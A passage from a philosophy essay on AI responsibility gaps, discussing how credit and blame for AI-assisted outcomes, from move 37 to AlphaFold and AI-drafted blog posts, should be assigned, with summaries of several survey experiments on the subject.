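So the claim that there is a gap seems to need something between these two meanings, and two recent proposals about blame suggest what it might be. Kiener points out in *AI and Responsibility* that a gap involves a need for responsibility as well as its absence. Nobody is responsible for the movements of the planets, but this is not a gap because nobody expects anyone to be. *Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva, 2024) describes a mismatch between the amount of responsibility that leading theories allow and the amount that "robust intuitions" suggest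 someone should bear.

A positive gap would then be a good result for which people still think somebody should get credit, even after they know how it came about and accept that no candidate qualifies. This rules out calculators and automated greetings. It leaves move 37 open, because commentators who knew that a program had played the move still admired it, but they may have admired only the move.

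### The same argument about blame

Tigard's reasoning about the birthday greeting also applies to negative responses such as blame. Suppose a driverless car kills a cyclist and a witness is furious with the manufacturer. She then learns that nobody could have foreseen or prevented the accident. If she reasons as Tigard did, she will conclude that blame was never fitting and that there is therefore no gap in blame either.

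Tigard accepts this conclusion, but for a different reason. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (Tigard, 2020), he rejects the assumption that AI creates a responsibility gap. Oimann and Tollon explain in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* that he sees responsibility as a flexible practice with several forms, such as holding people accountable and holding them answerable, so there is no single thing in which a gap could occur.

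Oimann and Tollon trace much of the disagreement about gaps to an older one about responsibility. Many philosophers think that facts about a person, such as how much control she had, determine whether she *is* responsible, and that other people's reactions should follow those facts. Others follow P. F. Strawson, who argued in 1962 that the practice of *holding* people responsible comes first. Among the seven authors they examine, Oimann and Tollon put Tigard on Strawson's side. They found no one who sides with Strawson and also believes in gaps.

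This may explain why Tigard finds it so natural that praise no longer seems fitting when there is no one to receive it. If responsibility consists in how people appropriately respond to each other, it is strange to call a response fitting when nobody could appropriately receive it. A philosopher who rejects this view of responsibility can more easily imagine our reactions not matching the facts. Strawson's followers do have to explain how a whole community could be wrong, for example if it began to blame small children. They usually say that responses must be fitting as well as common.

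### Wanting someone to blame

Danaher described a gap between people's reactions and the facts in 2016, four years before his paper with Nyholm. He argued that people naturally want to find somebody to punish when something causes harm. If a machine caused the harm and no human deserves punishment, that desire has no proper target. Danaher called this a retribution gap. He feared that people would punish scapegoats, that companies would shift blame onto their robots, and that people would lose trust in the law if such harms repeatedly went unpunished.

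One could define an achievement gap in the same way, as a desire to praise when there is no appropriate person to praise. This version avoids the contradiction, since people can want to do things that make no sense. Tigard answers that wanting to praise someone does not make praise seem fitting. People often want to hold someone responsible when nobody is, and if every such wish counted as a gap, gaps would be very common and hardly worth worrying about.

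That is a fair answer about the concept, but it does not address Danaher's practical worry, because an inappropriate desire can still create scapegoats. Whether people have the desire is a question for psychologists, and Kneer and Christen (2024) tried to answer it for blame in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*. They recruited 398 people online in the United States, Japan and Germany, and kept 307 (103 Americans, 87 Japanese and 117 Germans) after excluding those who failed an attention check, answered too fast or were not native speakers.

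Each participant read about a General Smith, who sends an aircraft to attack an enemy metal factory. The pilot instead bombs a column of surrendering soldiers and kills them all. Some participants read that the pilot was Woods, an experienced human, and the rest read that it was EMEX2, an AI system that could make its own decisions. Participants then used seven-point scales to rate how wrong the bombing was and how causally and morally responsible the pilot and the general were for the deaths.

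Participants in Kneer and Christen's study thought the bombing about equally wrong whether the pilot was a human or an AI. They held the human pilot more responsible than the AI pilot, by 0.62 standard deviations in the United States, 0.80 in Japan and 1.22 in Germany. Still, the AI's average rating for moral responsibility was above the middle of the scale in the United States and Germany, and not significantly different from the middle in Japan. Participants also held the general more responsible when he sent the AI than when he sent the human, by between 0.58 and 0.73 standard deviations. When Kneer and Christen averaged the ratings for pilot and general, they found no significant difference between the human and AI versions in any of the three countries.

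Kneer and Christen think the results support Danaher's hypothesis. The results do show that people keep assigning responsibility when a machine does the harm. But the questions were about responsibility, not about wanting to see anyone punished, so the evidence for a retributive desire is indirect. The ratings are closer to judgments than to desires, so it is harder for Tigard to dismiss them as mere psychology.

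But the participants don't seem to have experienced a gap, since they held the general and the AI responsible. There is a mismatch only if philosophers are right that neither deserved it, which was the original question. Participants could also blame the general in the ordinary way, for choosing to send an autonomous system into a war.

Kneer and Christen tested only blame. A similar study of praise might have General Smith send out a rescue aircraft whose pilot, human or AI, saves a boatload of refugees against the odds. If participants gave as much total praise in the AI version as in the human one, that would suggest that people want to find someone to praise, just as they want to find someone to blame. The blame results do not predict the outcome, since people may care much less about finding someone to praise.

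### Too many people to hold responsible

Kiener thinks the problem with AI is that too many people are responsible, not too few. By responsibility he means answerability, or owing others an explanation, and he argues that people can owe one without being at fault. In his main example, taken from Bernard Williams, a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would still be appalling if he told the parents that the death had nothing to do with him. Kiener proposes that a person is answerable for a harm if she caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against harms of that type.

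Many people meet this condition when an AI system does damage. In one of Kiener's cases, Carol wrote software that speeds up a self-driving car when the road looks clear, but it sometimes mistakes a gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the car's owner, fitted fuel-efficient tires that grip badly in the wet. The car speeds up in fog, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tires would have caused the crash alone, but Carol and Dan are both answerable for it. So are testers, regulators and others who contributed. Kiener denies that each person's responsibility shrinks as more people share it. The difficulty is practical, because nobody can call all of these people to account, and picking out a few would be arbitrary.

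The part of his condition about obligations does not carry over to praise, because nobody at DeepMind had a duty to guard against brilliant moves. If we substituted a duty to bring about a certain kind of good, AlphaGo's engineers would be answerable for move 37, because they were supposed to produce strong moves. But they could be answerable for it without being praiseworthy, just as Kiener's lorry driver is answerable without being blameworthy. Even when many people can explain their part in a success, there may be no one who deserves praise for it.

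On blame, Kiener replies that once people have a fair way of making each other answer for harms, it is unclear why they would need anything more when nobody is at fault. This may be true of harms, where victims mainly want an explanation and some assurance about the future, but it is less convincing for successes. A scientist who had to explain her result to everyone who asked, but got no credit for it, would probably think this unfair.

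Other ways of closing the gap in blame also fail for praise. Gong (2025) recommends assigning responsibility for bad outcomes mainly to people who voluntarily took the actions that put the situation out of control and expected to benefit from them. That seems fair when someone must bear a loss. But if a cancer-detecting program succeeds, the same rule would direct praise to a hospital manager who bought it only because it was cheap. She doesn't deserve admiration for expecting to save money, even though that expectation is a reason to hold her responsible if the program fails.

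In *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, Veluwenkamp (2025) argues that existing definitions of a responsibility gap are defective. He replaces the concept with an "epistemic responsibility gap", which arises when it is hard to identify who is to blame, and a "control misalignment", which arises when the wrong people or systems have control.

The epistemic concept works well for praise. Outsiders often cannot tell which of the people behind an AI system made the decisive contribution, and this would be an epistemic gap even if one of those people plainly deserves the praise. Better records could solve this problem. Danaher and Nyholm raised a different problem about move 37, which is that even complete records of who did what might leave nobody to praise for the move.

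The control half has no obvious counterpart for praise. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks explain that lack of control over a machine matters for harms because it exposes people to unacceptable risks. With AlphaGo, the engineers' lack of control over particular moves was part of what made it strong. They were much worse at Go than the program, so if they had chosen its moves, they would have deserved full credit for them, but the program would have played much worse.

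### Who is harmed

Tigard ends by asking who is supposed to suffer from an achievement gap. In a blame gap, the person who suffers has a grievance and nobody to take it to. She may want an apology or compensation, and she is worse off without them. *Reactive Attitudes and AI-Agents* considers how such victims can make sense of what has happened to them. The corresponding person in an achievement gap would have praise to give and nobody to give it to. Tigard allows that this might be disappointing but doesn't find it very worrying. He adds that courts and insurers have reasons to find someone to pay for damage, whereas workplaces often have no system for finding someone to praise.

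He may dismiss disappointment a little too quickly. If a program catches a patient's tumor early, she might badly want to thank somebody. But she has her health and can thank the hospital, while the cyclist's family has no such consolation.

Danaher has since argued that people should sometimes welcome responsibility gaps, because a machine can spare them the burden of a tragic choice. That benefit has no counterpart for praise either, since few people want to be spared credit for their successes.

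Danaher and Nyholm say that the harm falls on workers, who lose the chance to achieve something and perhaps some of the meaning of their work. Tigard replies that to identify the harmed workers, we have to say that they don't deserve praise for the result, but people who don't deserve praise lose nothing by not getting it. He compares this puzzle to the non-identity problem in philosophy, the question of whether an act can harm people who would never have existed without it.

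The comparison is poor because Ewa existed before the software arrived and can compare her two jobs. She has lost a chance to earn praise, even though nobody wrongs her by withholding it for the software's pun. Her loss is similar to that of a student barred from an exam, who is not owed a grade but has lost the chance to earn one. Tigard does not deny this kind of loss, and he supports the remedies that Danaher and Nyholm propose for it, including more emphasis on teamwork and more opportunities for achievement outside work.

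## Why AI users lose credit but keep blame

Suppose the software had also mistranslated a sentence in chapter nine, and Ewa had approved the chapter without comparing it to the Polish. She would deserve blame for the mistake, even though she deserves no credit for the pun.

Porsdam Mann, Earp, Nyholm, Danaher and colleagues (2023), in *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry*, argue that people who work with large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, generally find it harder to deserve credit than blame. A person can deserve blame for a bad result she never intended if she was reckless or negligent. To deserve credit for a good result, she must make some effort, show some talent or sacrifice something for it. A language model lets people produce text with very little of any of these, but they can still be careless with what it produces.

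### One prompt, two posts

Nadia runs a gardening club's website. She asks a language model for a post about preserving vegetables in jars, skims the result and publishes it. The post happens to be excellent. It explains that boiling jars of green beans does not destroy the spores that cause botulism, a dangerous form of food poisoning, and it tells readers to use a pressure canner. It may have saved the life of a member who had been about to boil her jars.

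Now suppose Nadia types the same prompt and skims the result just as quickly, but the post says that boiling is enough. A member follows the advice and ends up in hospital.

Nadia deserves blame for the harmful post. People who publish advice about food safety ought to check it, and she could have done so in ten minutes. Her lack of effort doesn't excuse her, because it is what she did wrong. The same lack of effort leaves her little claim to credit for the useful post. The member might thank her for running the website, but she knew nothing about botulism, did not write the warning and would have published bad advice just as readily.

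Without AI, Nadia might have spent a weekend reading about the subject and writing the post herself. She would have earned credit for a good post and deserved blame for a careless mistake about the beans. By using the model, she loses the credit but is no less to blame for such a mistake.

The central claim of *Generative AI Entails a Credit-Blame Asymmetry*, which Danaher quotes on his blog, is that generative AI "elevates the bar for earning credit" while the standards for blame stay the same. The phrase about the bar is a little misleading, because Nadia would also have needed effort, talent or sacrifice to earn credit before language models existed. The standard for credit is the same, but the software now does the work that would have earned it for her. Someone who forwards a chain email about preserving beans is in much the same position, so the asymmetry is not unique to AI, though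 AI makes it far more common.

The standard for blame is still reasonable care, but reasonable care may require more from someone who uses AI. Porsdam Mann and colleagues say that people who vet text need to pay extra attention when a model has generated it. A retired food scientist writing from memory may have less to check than Nadia does.

The asymmetry is worst for careless users. But if Nadia spends an afternoon checking every statement in a post against official guidance, she has some claim to credit when the post turns out well, and a good excuse when the guidance is wrong and somebody falls ill.

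One could object that Nadia was equally careless both times and that only luck made one post useful and the other harmful. Zimmerman holds that consequences add nothing to blame, so on his view she deserves as much blame for the useful post as for the harmful one. This changes how we describe the asymmetry, but it doesn't help AI users, who would then deserve blame for careless publishing whatever the outcome.

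The problem grows when a short prompt produces more work than the user can readily check. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave groups of AI agents a brief description of a topic or field, but no scientific ideas, and told them to keep making progress. Within weeks the agents had produced research notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimization theory and physical science. Gusev and Bernal Neira estimate that a full review would take them months. They found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, and they released the rest while stating clearly that they had not checked everything. A researcher who instead published the whole collection as his own finished work would have a weak claim to credit for the correct results and would deserve blame for any errors he should have caught.

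### An experiment in four countries

In *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) tested whether the public agrees with the argument so far about what people deserve. They surveyed 1,802 people between July and September 2023: 448 in the United Kingdom, 463 in the United States, 603 in China and 288 in Singapore. The samples were nationally representative by age and gender.

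Each participant read one of six stories about Robin, who publishes a blog post after quickly skimming it. Robin either generates the post with a standard language model such as ChatGPT, generates it with a personalized model that has had extra training on Robin's earlier writing, or writes it without AI, using information from the internet. The post is full of either useful information or harmful disinformation. Participants who read about a useful post rated how much credit Robin deserved, from 0 ("none at all") to 100 ("all of it"). Those who read about a harmful post rated blame on a similar scale.

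The table gives the differences between average ratings, in points. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Comparison | UK | US | China | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit: standard model compared with no AI | −18.5* | −24.7* | −11.8* | no data |
| Credit: personalized model compared with no AI | −4.2 | −7.2 | −6.7 | no data |
| Credit: personalized compared with standard model | +14.3* | +17.6* | +5.1 | +17.6* |
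| Blame: standard model compared with no AI | +11.4* | +5.5 | −3.1 | no data |
| Blame: personalized model compared with no AI | +13.2* | +2.7 | +2.2 | no data |
| Blame: personalized compared with standard model | +1.8 | −2.7 | +5.3* | +3.7 |

Earp and colleagues discarded the Singapore data on writing without AI because a programming error meant that participants saw information about language models before they gave their ratings.

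There is good evidence that people give less credit to someone who uses a standard model. Credit fell by 0.74 standard deviations in the UK, 0.96 in the US and 0.59 in China, which are conventionally considered medium to large effects.

The evidence about blame is more mixed. In no country did using AI significantly reduce Robin's blame, so users seem to keep it. But British participants blamed Robin more for using either kind of model, by 0.67 standard deviations for the standard one and 0.78 for the personalized one, which contradicts the claim that blame stays the same, at least in Britain. Earp and colleagues had not expected this. They suggest some participants may have traced errors to faults in Robin's own past writing, but that could only explain the result for the personalized model. Perhaps some people think relying on a language model is itself careless, as did one participant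 in Singapore who complained of "blind faith in technology".

The differences in the US and China were not significant, but this doesn't show that they were zero. Like the British participants, the Americans gave more blame for using the standard model, in their case by 5.5 points.

Earp and colleagues also found that participants in every country gave more blame for the harmful post than credit for the useful one. They warn that credit and blame were on different scales, which makes the comparison questionable. The gap also appeared when Robin used no AI, so AI cannot be the whole explanation.

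The researchers preregistered two predictions, recording them publicly before analysing the data. They predicted that people would give more credit for using a personalized model than a standard one, and that the type of model would make little difference to blame. The prediction about credit held everywhere except China. The prediction about blame held except for a small difference in China, which was no longer significant once the analysis accounted for participants' experience of language models and attitudes to technology. The researchers made no formal prediction about using AI compared with not using it, although the asymmetry between credit and blame depends mostly on that comparison.

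Effort alone does not easily explain the results for the personalized model. Robin skimmed and published the post in the same way whichever model produced it, but received significantly more credit for using the personalized one in three of the four countries. Robin received about as much credit for using it as for writing by hand, although the difference in China only just missed significance. Participants' comments suggest that they counted Robin's earlier work. A woman in Singapore wrote that the model drew on "Robin's own work". This fits Danaher and Nyholm's view that years of preparation count toward an achievement. Earp and colleagues suggest that personalized models could partly close the achievement gap. If they are right, people do not withhold credit merely because a machine wrote the words.

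### Dividing credit between people and machines

Earp and colleagues asked only about Robin. Other experiments have asked how people divide credit among everyone involved, including the AI.

*Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020) begins with the portrait *Edmond de Belamy*, which Christie's sold in October 2018 for $432,500 after estimating its value at $10,000. Obvious, a French art collective, had selected, printed and marketed the image. The collective seems to have made it by lightly adapting code that a 19-year-old artist, Robbie Barrat, had put online. Obvious received all the money, while Christie's told the public that the portrait was "not the product of a human mind".

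Participants in their experiments read a similar story. In one version the picture sold at a prestigious auction house, and in another it broke copyright law and led to a fine. On average, participants held the artist who trained the system most responsible, followed by the curator who chose the picture, the technologist who wrote the learning algorithm, and the crowd whose pictures had served as training data. The money they awarded and the fines they imposed followed the same order.

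In a further experiment, Epstein and colleagues varied whether they described the system as an artist in its own right or as a human artist's tool. When they described it as an artist, participants gave more responsibility to the AI and the technologist and less to the human artist, whose share of the money also fell. So a press release that praises an AI's creativity can take some credit away from the person using it.

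This experiment does not fit the credit–blame asymmetry very well. If describing AI as an agent reduced users' credit but not their blame, it should have reduced the artist's award but not the fine. Epstein and colleagues found no such interaction, and the artist lost responsibility for both good and bad outcomes. However, they compared two descriptions of an AI system, not work done with and without AI, and their artist broke copyright law rather than failing to check something. The participants were also judging the image generators of 2018, before most people had used one.

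When someone chooses to commit a harm, people still put most of the blame on the human. In the bank-hacking experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, blame ratings averaged about 94 for the person and 25 for the AI when the AI gave the instruction to make money.

In *Which Contributions Deserve Credit?*, He, Houde and Weisz (2025) surveyed 155 colleagues at a multinational technology company. Half imagined writing something at work with an AI system, and the rest imagined writing it with a human colleague. For each kind of help from the partner, they rated authorship on a scale from −3 (I am the sole author) through 0 (we are equal authors) to +3 (my partner is the sole author).

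Participants gave a partner more credit for contributing to the content than for improving the form. An AI received no credit for fixing spelling but counted as a secondary author when it added new ideas, with an average score of −1.03. Partners also received more credit for writing more of the text. A human who wrote half of it averaged −0.16 and counted as an equal author, while an AI that wrote half averaged −0.67 and counted as a secondary author. When the partner wrote all of it, the scores were 2.70 for a human and 2.05 for an AI. *Who Shaped What?* (2026), a study of AI image editing, reviews similar work and concludes that people do not judge creative contributions by the amount of activity alone.

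In most of these cases, participants kept more credit for themselves when their partner was an AI. Someone who asks an AI to write a whole report seems to lose less credit than someone who asks a colleague to do it. This is compatible with the loss of credit that Earp and colleagues found, because they compared Robin's AI use with working alone.

The scale that He and colleagues used cannot show whether any credit goes missing, because each point taken from the AI goes to the participant, so nobody could answer that a good paragraph belonged to neither. Participants also judged themselves in an imagined situation, and an outsider might have been less generous to them.

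### What disclosure costs

Robin's readers would not normally know how the blog post was produced unless Robin told them. Several experiments have looked at what happens when people disclose that they used AI.

*The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports thirteen experiments on how disclosing AI use affects trust. More than 5,000 people took part, according to *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025). In every experiment, participants trusted those who disclosed AI use less than those who did not. Trust fell by 16% among students who learned that a professor used AI for grading, by 18% among investors when a firm's advertisements disclosed AI use, and by 20% among clients when graphic designers disclosed it. Trust still fell when people said that AI had only done the proofreading or that a human had reviewed the output.

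Keeping quiet is also risky, because trust fell further when somebody else exposed the AI use.

Schilke and Reimann's later paper, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), looks for the reason. In an experiment, 94 people imagined working in a warehouse and read a letter from the managing director dismissing a coworker. Those who saw that he had drafted it with ChatGPT trusted him 0.46 standard deviations less. They also rated his behaviour as less typical, and thought him less authentic and less committed to his job. Maslen and colleagues make costly commitment the basis of praise, and observers may treat AI use as a sign that this commitment is missing. Schilke and Reimann argue that people first notice something unusual and then question the person's commitment and sincerity, but they acknowledge that the experiment cannot establish this order.

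The thirteen experiments measured trust, defined as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable to another person's actions. Trust differs from credit because it concerns what that person might do next. Someone could give the director full credit for a well-written letter and still not want to work for him. The experiments therefore show that admitting AI use reduces trust, but provide only indirect evidence that it reduces credit for the work.

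Another experiment measured whether people would take away AI users' rewards. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, Niszczota and Grützner (2026) first paid people in the UK to count emojis in five grids, such as frogs among broccoli. Some could click a button to see a language model's answer. Then 491 other people each received 40 pence and could spend some of it to reduce the £1 bonuses of workers who had got every answer right. Each penny spent removed five pence from a worker's bonus, and the spender gained nothing.

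Participants destroyed an average of 36% of the bonus of workers who had used the model for all five grids, and they destroyed more the more a worker had used it. Destroying bonuses was cheap, since removing 36 pence cost about seven. Counting emojis is also an unusual job because a person can contribute hardly anything except effort. People might be more forgiving of a doctor who uses AI to find a tumor.

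Workers who had not used the model could lose money too. Participants destroyed more of a worker's money when they had only her word that she had not used it than when they could see that she had never clicked the button. An honest worker who did all the counting herself could therefore be penalized because other people might be lying.

### When nearly everyone uses AI

The participants in these experiments may have been reacting partly to novelty. Earp and colleagues collected their data less than a year after ChatGPT's release, and began by telling people that they might have heard of "a new technology". Schilke and Reimann suggest that AI use may stop arousing suspicion once it becomes routine, so people might never question the user's commitment. But they also wrote in an article on a University of Arizona website that it is unclear whether the penalty will fade. Their combined analysis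 in *The transparency dilemma* found that the penalty was smaller, but still present, among people with favorable attitudes to technology.

The best evidence that the penalty for disclosing AI use can disappear comes from software engineering. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 447 Microsoft engineers recruited in October and November 2025. Of these, 97.8% used AI to generate code at least occasionally. Each engineer reviewed the same four pieces of code, which were randomly labeled as written by a junior or senior author, with or without AI.

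The AI label made no detectable difference to the ratings of the code or its author. The estimated effect on the author's competence rating was −0.034 on a standardised scale (95% confidence interval −0.130 to +0.061). Butler and colleagues compare this with a study by Gai and colleagues at a large Chinese technology company, where reviewers rated engineers who used AI 9% lower on competence. Only 41% of those reviewers had adopted AI themselves. The penalty was 0.46 standard deviations among non-adopters and a negligible 0.02 among adopters.

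These results suggest, but don't prove, that the penalty shrinks as reviewers start to use AI themselves. Engineers who adopt AI may already have had a higher opinion of it, and neither study followed the same people as their habits changed. Ober also quotes Reimann saying that the loss of trust persisted among frequent AI users, so personal familiarity may not be enough to reduce the penalty. Whether everybody else at work uses AI too, or whether reviewers can read the code and judge for themselves, may matter more.

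Butler and colleagues put the label in the short message that accompanied the code and did not ask the Microsoft reviewers whether they had seen it, so some may have missed it. At least some noticed it, because reviewers mentioned AI more often in feedback on code with the AI label (28 of 238 comments, compared with 7 of 236 without it).

Three of the four pieces of code contained deliberate bugs, so the study is also relevant to blame, although reviewers were not asked about blame directly. They were asked whether the author was irresponsible. The AI label had no detectable effect on their answers, so reviewers apparently thought neither better nor worse of people who let bugs through while using AI.

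Engineers may also be unusual. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), which surveyed people in three waves, found that participants increasingly accepted AI as a legitimate tool at work but still thought using it for an academic thesis crossed an ethical line. This may be because a thesis is supposed to show what the student can do, whereas an employer mostly wants code that works. If so, the penalty should last longest where the work serves as evidence of a person's own ability.

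### Receiving credit and deserving it

Getting credit is different from deserving it. In the Microsoft study, reviewers rated identical code as less readable and less secure when it was labeled as a junior engineer's work. A job title may indicate an engineer's general competence, but it doesn't change how readable the code is. People who misjudge code because of a job title could also misjudge it because of an AI label.

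In the emoji-counting experiment, a worker who truthfully said she had not used the model deserved as much credit for her counting as a worker participants could observe, but she stood to lose more of her bonus. Better evidence that she had done the work herself would have protected her. In other cases, everyone may know exactly what the AI did and still disagree about credit. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026), a position paper on AI-assisted work, points out that a record of what an AI contributed cannot determine whether that contribution should reduce a person's professional credit.

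Earp and colleagues' results are harder to dismiss as mistakes about the facts, because participants knew how Robin had produced the post and were asked how much credit Robin *deserved*. Their answers are reasonable evidence that the ordinary idea of credit is sensitive to who did the work, but they cannot settle philosophical disputes. A philosopher might reply that Robin had already received credit for the earlier writing, and that having a personalized model does not entitle Robin to that credit again each time the model produces a new post.

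The same caution applies if the penalty fades. Observers may stop penalizing AI users because they have learned how much skill goes into using AI well, in which case their earlier judgments were too harsh. But they may also stop because they no longer notice AI use, or because they use it themselves and would rather not think about it. If every gardening club published posts the way Nadia does, her members might stop asking who wrote them, even though she would still have known nothing about botulism.

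## Praising the developers or the users

Nadia knew nothing about botulism, so someone who wants to praise a person for the warning on her website might look to the people who built the language model. They put a lot of work into the model, but it is quite possible that none of them ever thought about canning beans.

Developers do most of their work before anyone uses the system. A good user may know a lot about what she is asking for but almost nothing about how the system works. Whether either of them deserves praise depends on their control, knowledge, contribution and effort, and on what we are praising them for.

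### Building the player and playing the move

Danaher and Nyholm deny that AlphaGo's programmers were responsible for its particular moves, partly because its workings were opaque to the programmers. This is consistent with praising the programmers for creating AlphaGo.

The engineers have a strong claim to praise for building AlphaGo. They chose the goal and the training methods, knew what they were trying to make, and put a lot of skilled work into it. Their claim to credit for move 37 is much weaker, because they did not foresee it and put no effort into studying that position. Being necessary for the move does not by itself earn them credit for it, since whoever taught them to program was necessary too.

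One could reply that people who mean to create a general ability deserve some credit when it is used well, as teachers and coaches do. Lee Sedol's teachers could not have foreseen move 78, and may have been too weak as players to find it themselves, but they taught him so that he would find moves like it. AlphaGo's engineers likewise meant it to find strong moves, which it did.

Comparing the engineers to teachers supports less praise for them than it seems to. Lee's teacher gets credit for making Lee so good, and move 78 is evidence of how well the teaching went, but most of the praise for the move goes to Lee, who played it. If the engineers were AlphaGo's teachers, most of the praise for move 37 would go to AlphaGo, as *Artificial achievements* (2023) argues it should, or to nobody. But the engineers have a better claim than a teacher in one respect. A student's own talent and practice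 limit the teacher's share of the praise, whereas the engineers built AlphaGo as well as training it.

Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, gives a reason to take the developers' larger share seriously. He argues that a machine may choose its actions but is excused from responsibility for them, because its designers determined in advance the beliefs and desires behind its choices. That seems right about AlphaGo's aim of winning, which the engineers built in, but less convincing about how it judges a particular position, which it learned partly by playing against itself.

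Developers have a stronger claim to praise for a particular output when one of their design decisions explains it. Suppose the designers of Matthias's lung cancer program chose to accept more false alarms, and the program finds a small tumor that it would otherwise have missed. The designers had never heard of the patient, but they made that choice for the sake of people in her position, so she has good reason to thank them.

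AlphaGo's engineers had it play against itself so that it could improve on human games. They can therefore claim some credit for its finding good moves, such as Move 37, that hardly any professional would have considered, but not for the understanding of Go that Move 37 showed.

Developers of general-purpose models may not even have intended the general ability. As Klenk (2025) notes in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, language models began to translate, summarize and reason as developers made them larger, without being explicitly taught to. The first developers to find that their model could translate were in some ways like the discoverer of penicillin. They were lucky, but they needed skill to be in a position to get lucky. Developers now train models for many of these abilities on purpose, which gives them a better claim to praise.

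An achievement can involve some luck. Danaher and Nyholm contrast a lottery winner with Bill Gates, who came from a fairly wealthy family and grew up at the right time to profit from personal computers. But Gates also put deliberate effort into programming and running a company, so they think his part in becoming rich didn't depend too much on luck to be an achievement, even if he has more money than he deserves. An AI company that started when fast chips happened to become cheap could make a similar argument.

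### What the AlphaFold prize honored

Part of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to the makers of an AI system. Since the 1970s, researchers had tried to predict a protein's shape, which is crucial to its function, from its amino acid sequence. In 2020 Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper presented AlphaFold2, a model that could do this. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' prize announcement, *They cracked the code for proteins’ amazing structures* (2024), they have used it to predict the structures of virtually all the 200 million proteins that researchers have identified, and more than two million people in 190 countries have used it.

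The Academy gave Hassabis and Jumper half of the prize "for protein structure prediction". It was probably crediting them for developing AlphaFold, not for every structure AlphaFold has predicted. In the rest of the announcement, the Academy honors them for developing a model that solved a 50-year-old problem and does not single out any structure that the model predicted.

Hassabis and Jumper easily meet the conditions for that praise. They set out to predict protein structures and built a model that does, and they did not need to know anything about a particular protein to succeed. The 200 million predictions matter because they show how valuable the model is, but the laureates do not deserve separate praise for each one, just as nobody congratulates an engineer again every time a truck crosses her bridge.

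Karlan separates building a model from making discoveries with it. He thinks that building and maintaining complex models is almost certainly an achievement, but that if neural networks made all the significant discoveries in a field, people would no longer take part in the science's own achievements. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, by contrast, called the prediction of protein structures one of the "discoveries" it was recognizing. The two views are compatible in this case because how to predict structures was itself a scientific problem, and people solved it by building a model. The makers of a general-purpose system could not use the same argument if it solved a chemical problem they had never heard of.

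The other half of the prize went to David Baker of the University of Washington "for computational protein design". Here the Academy did mention a particular product, a protein unlike any other that Baker designed in 2003. He also relied on software, his own program Rosetta, but he was trying to design a new protein and used the program to do it, so he has a claim to the protein as well as the program.

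The Nobel Prize shows that an institution can honor people for an AI system without pretending that they produced each of its results. It does not prove that the winners deserve moral praise, or deserve it more than the rest of their team. The announcement emphasizes the benefit to humankind, but a discovery that took little effort and a lot of luck could be just as beneficial.

It also allows users to earn credit of their own. The Academy mentions that researchers can now create images of enzymes that break down plastic. AlphaFold's makers didn't need to know that a given enzyme existed, but the biologist who asked for its structure presumably had a reason to think it was worth studying.

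### Three routes to the same plan

Suppose three eye clinics each have an eight-month waiting list. Their managers, Colin, Denise and Ruth, ask the same AI system for help and end up with identical plans. Technicians will carry out scans and pressure tests in evening sessions, and doctors will read the results later. Patients will see a doctor in person only if their eyes have got worse, and then within a week. The wait at each clinic falls to three months.

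Colin asks an AI system "How can we shorten our waiting list?", skims the plan it produces and forwards it to his staff. He could have rejected the plan, but he could not have explained why it was a good one. If the plan had been to cancel every second appointment, he might have forwarded that too. He deserves a little credit for asking, since some managers would have done nothing, and more if he works hard to put the plan into practice, but almost none for the plan itself.

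If half the system's plans are bad, Colin was lucky to get a good one. If nearly all of them are good, luck had little to do with it, and he might seem to meet Danaher and Nyholm's requirement that the result not be a matter of luck. But that reliability comes from the system, not from any skill of Colin's. As AI systems improve, successes like his will depend less on luck, but they will be no more the user's own achievements.

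Denise spends a week on the problem and sends the system sixty messages. She asks for twenty plans, rejects most of them, combines two and has the system revise the result. She makes more effort than Colin, and other people may give her credit for that alone. *Language models assign responsibility based on actual rather than counterfactual contributions* (Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on a collaborative task in which people assigned responsibility and reward according to how hard someone tried or could have tried. The tested language models' judgments depended mostly on how much each participant actually did.

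Denise's sixty messages might show careful judgment, or she might have just kept trying until she got lucky. To find out which, we could ask whether she would have noticed if a plan that looked good left people with rising eye pressure waiting for weeks. If so, her choice shows some skill. A photographer who takes 300 pictures and prints the best one earns credit in much the same way, even if the good light was an accident.

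Denise may not be able to explain her choice well. This counts against her if competence depends on justified true beliefs, as Bradford holds. Karlan prefers an account based on a person's capacities and dispositions. On that account, a manager who reliably recognizes good plans can be competent even if she can't explain her reasons.

Denise can also take credit for the features of the plan that resulted from her instructions. She told the system that the clinic could not hire more doctors and that many patients had jobs and lived an hour away, so the plan has evening sessions and fewer trips. The system came up with the idea of separating the tests from the doctor's appointment, and Denise only recognized that it was good.

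Ruth has run eye clinics for fifteen years. She has noticed that most appointments end with a doctor telling the patient that nothing has changed, and she asks the system to design a clinic where those patients don't need to see a doctor. It drafts a plan in a minute. When she tests the plan against last year's records, she finds that eleven patients whose eyes were getting worse would have waited six weeks to see anyone, so she has the system add the one-week limit. Colin's plan happened to include that limit from the start, but he would not have noticed if it had been missing.

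Ruth wrote less of her plan than she would have without AI, but she has a strong claim to credit for it. She found the problem that the plan solves, she understands why the solution works, and she could have stopped or corrected it at any stage. Her effort on the day was modest, but it drew on years of experience. Klenk remarks that generative AI can help a scholar who is not a native speaker separate the skill of communicating ideas from the skill of having and testing good ones, and Ruth likewise handed over only the drafting.

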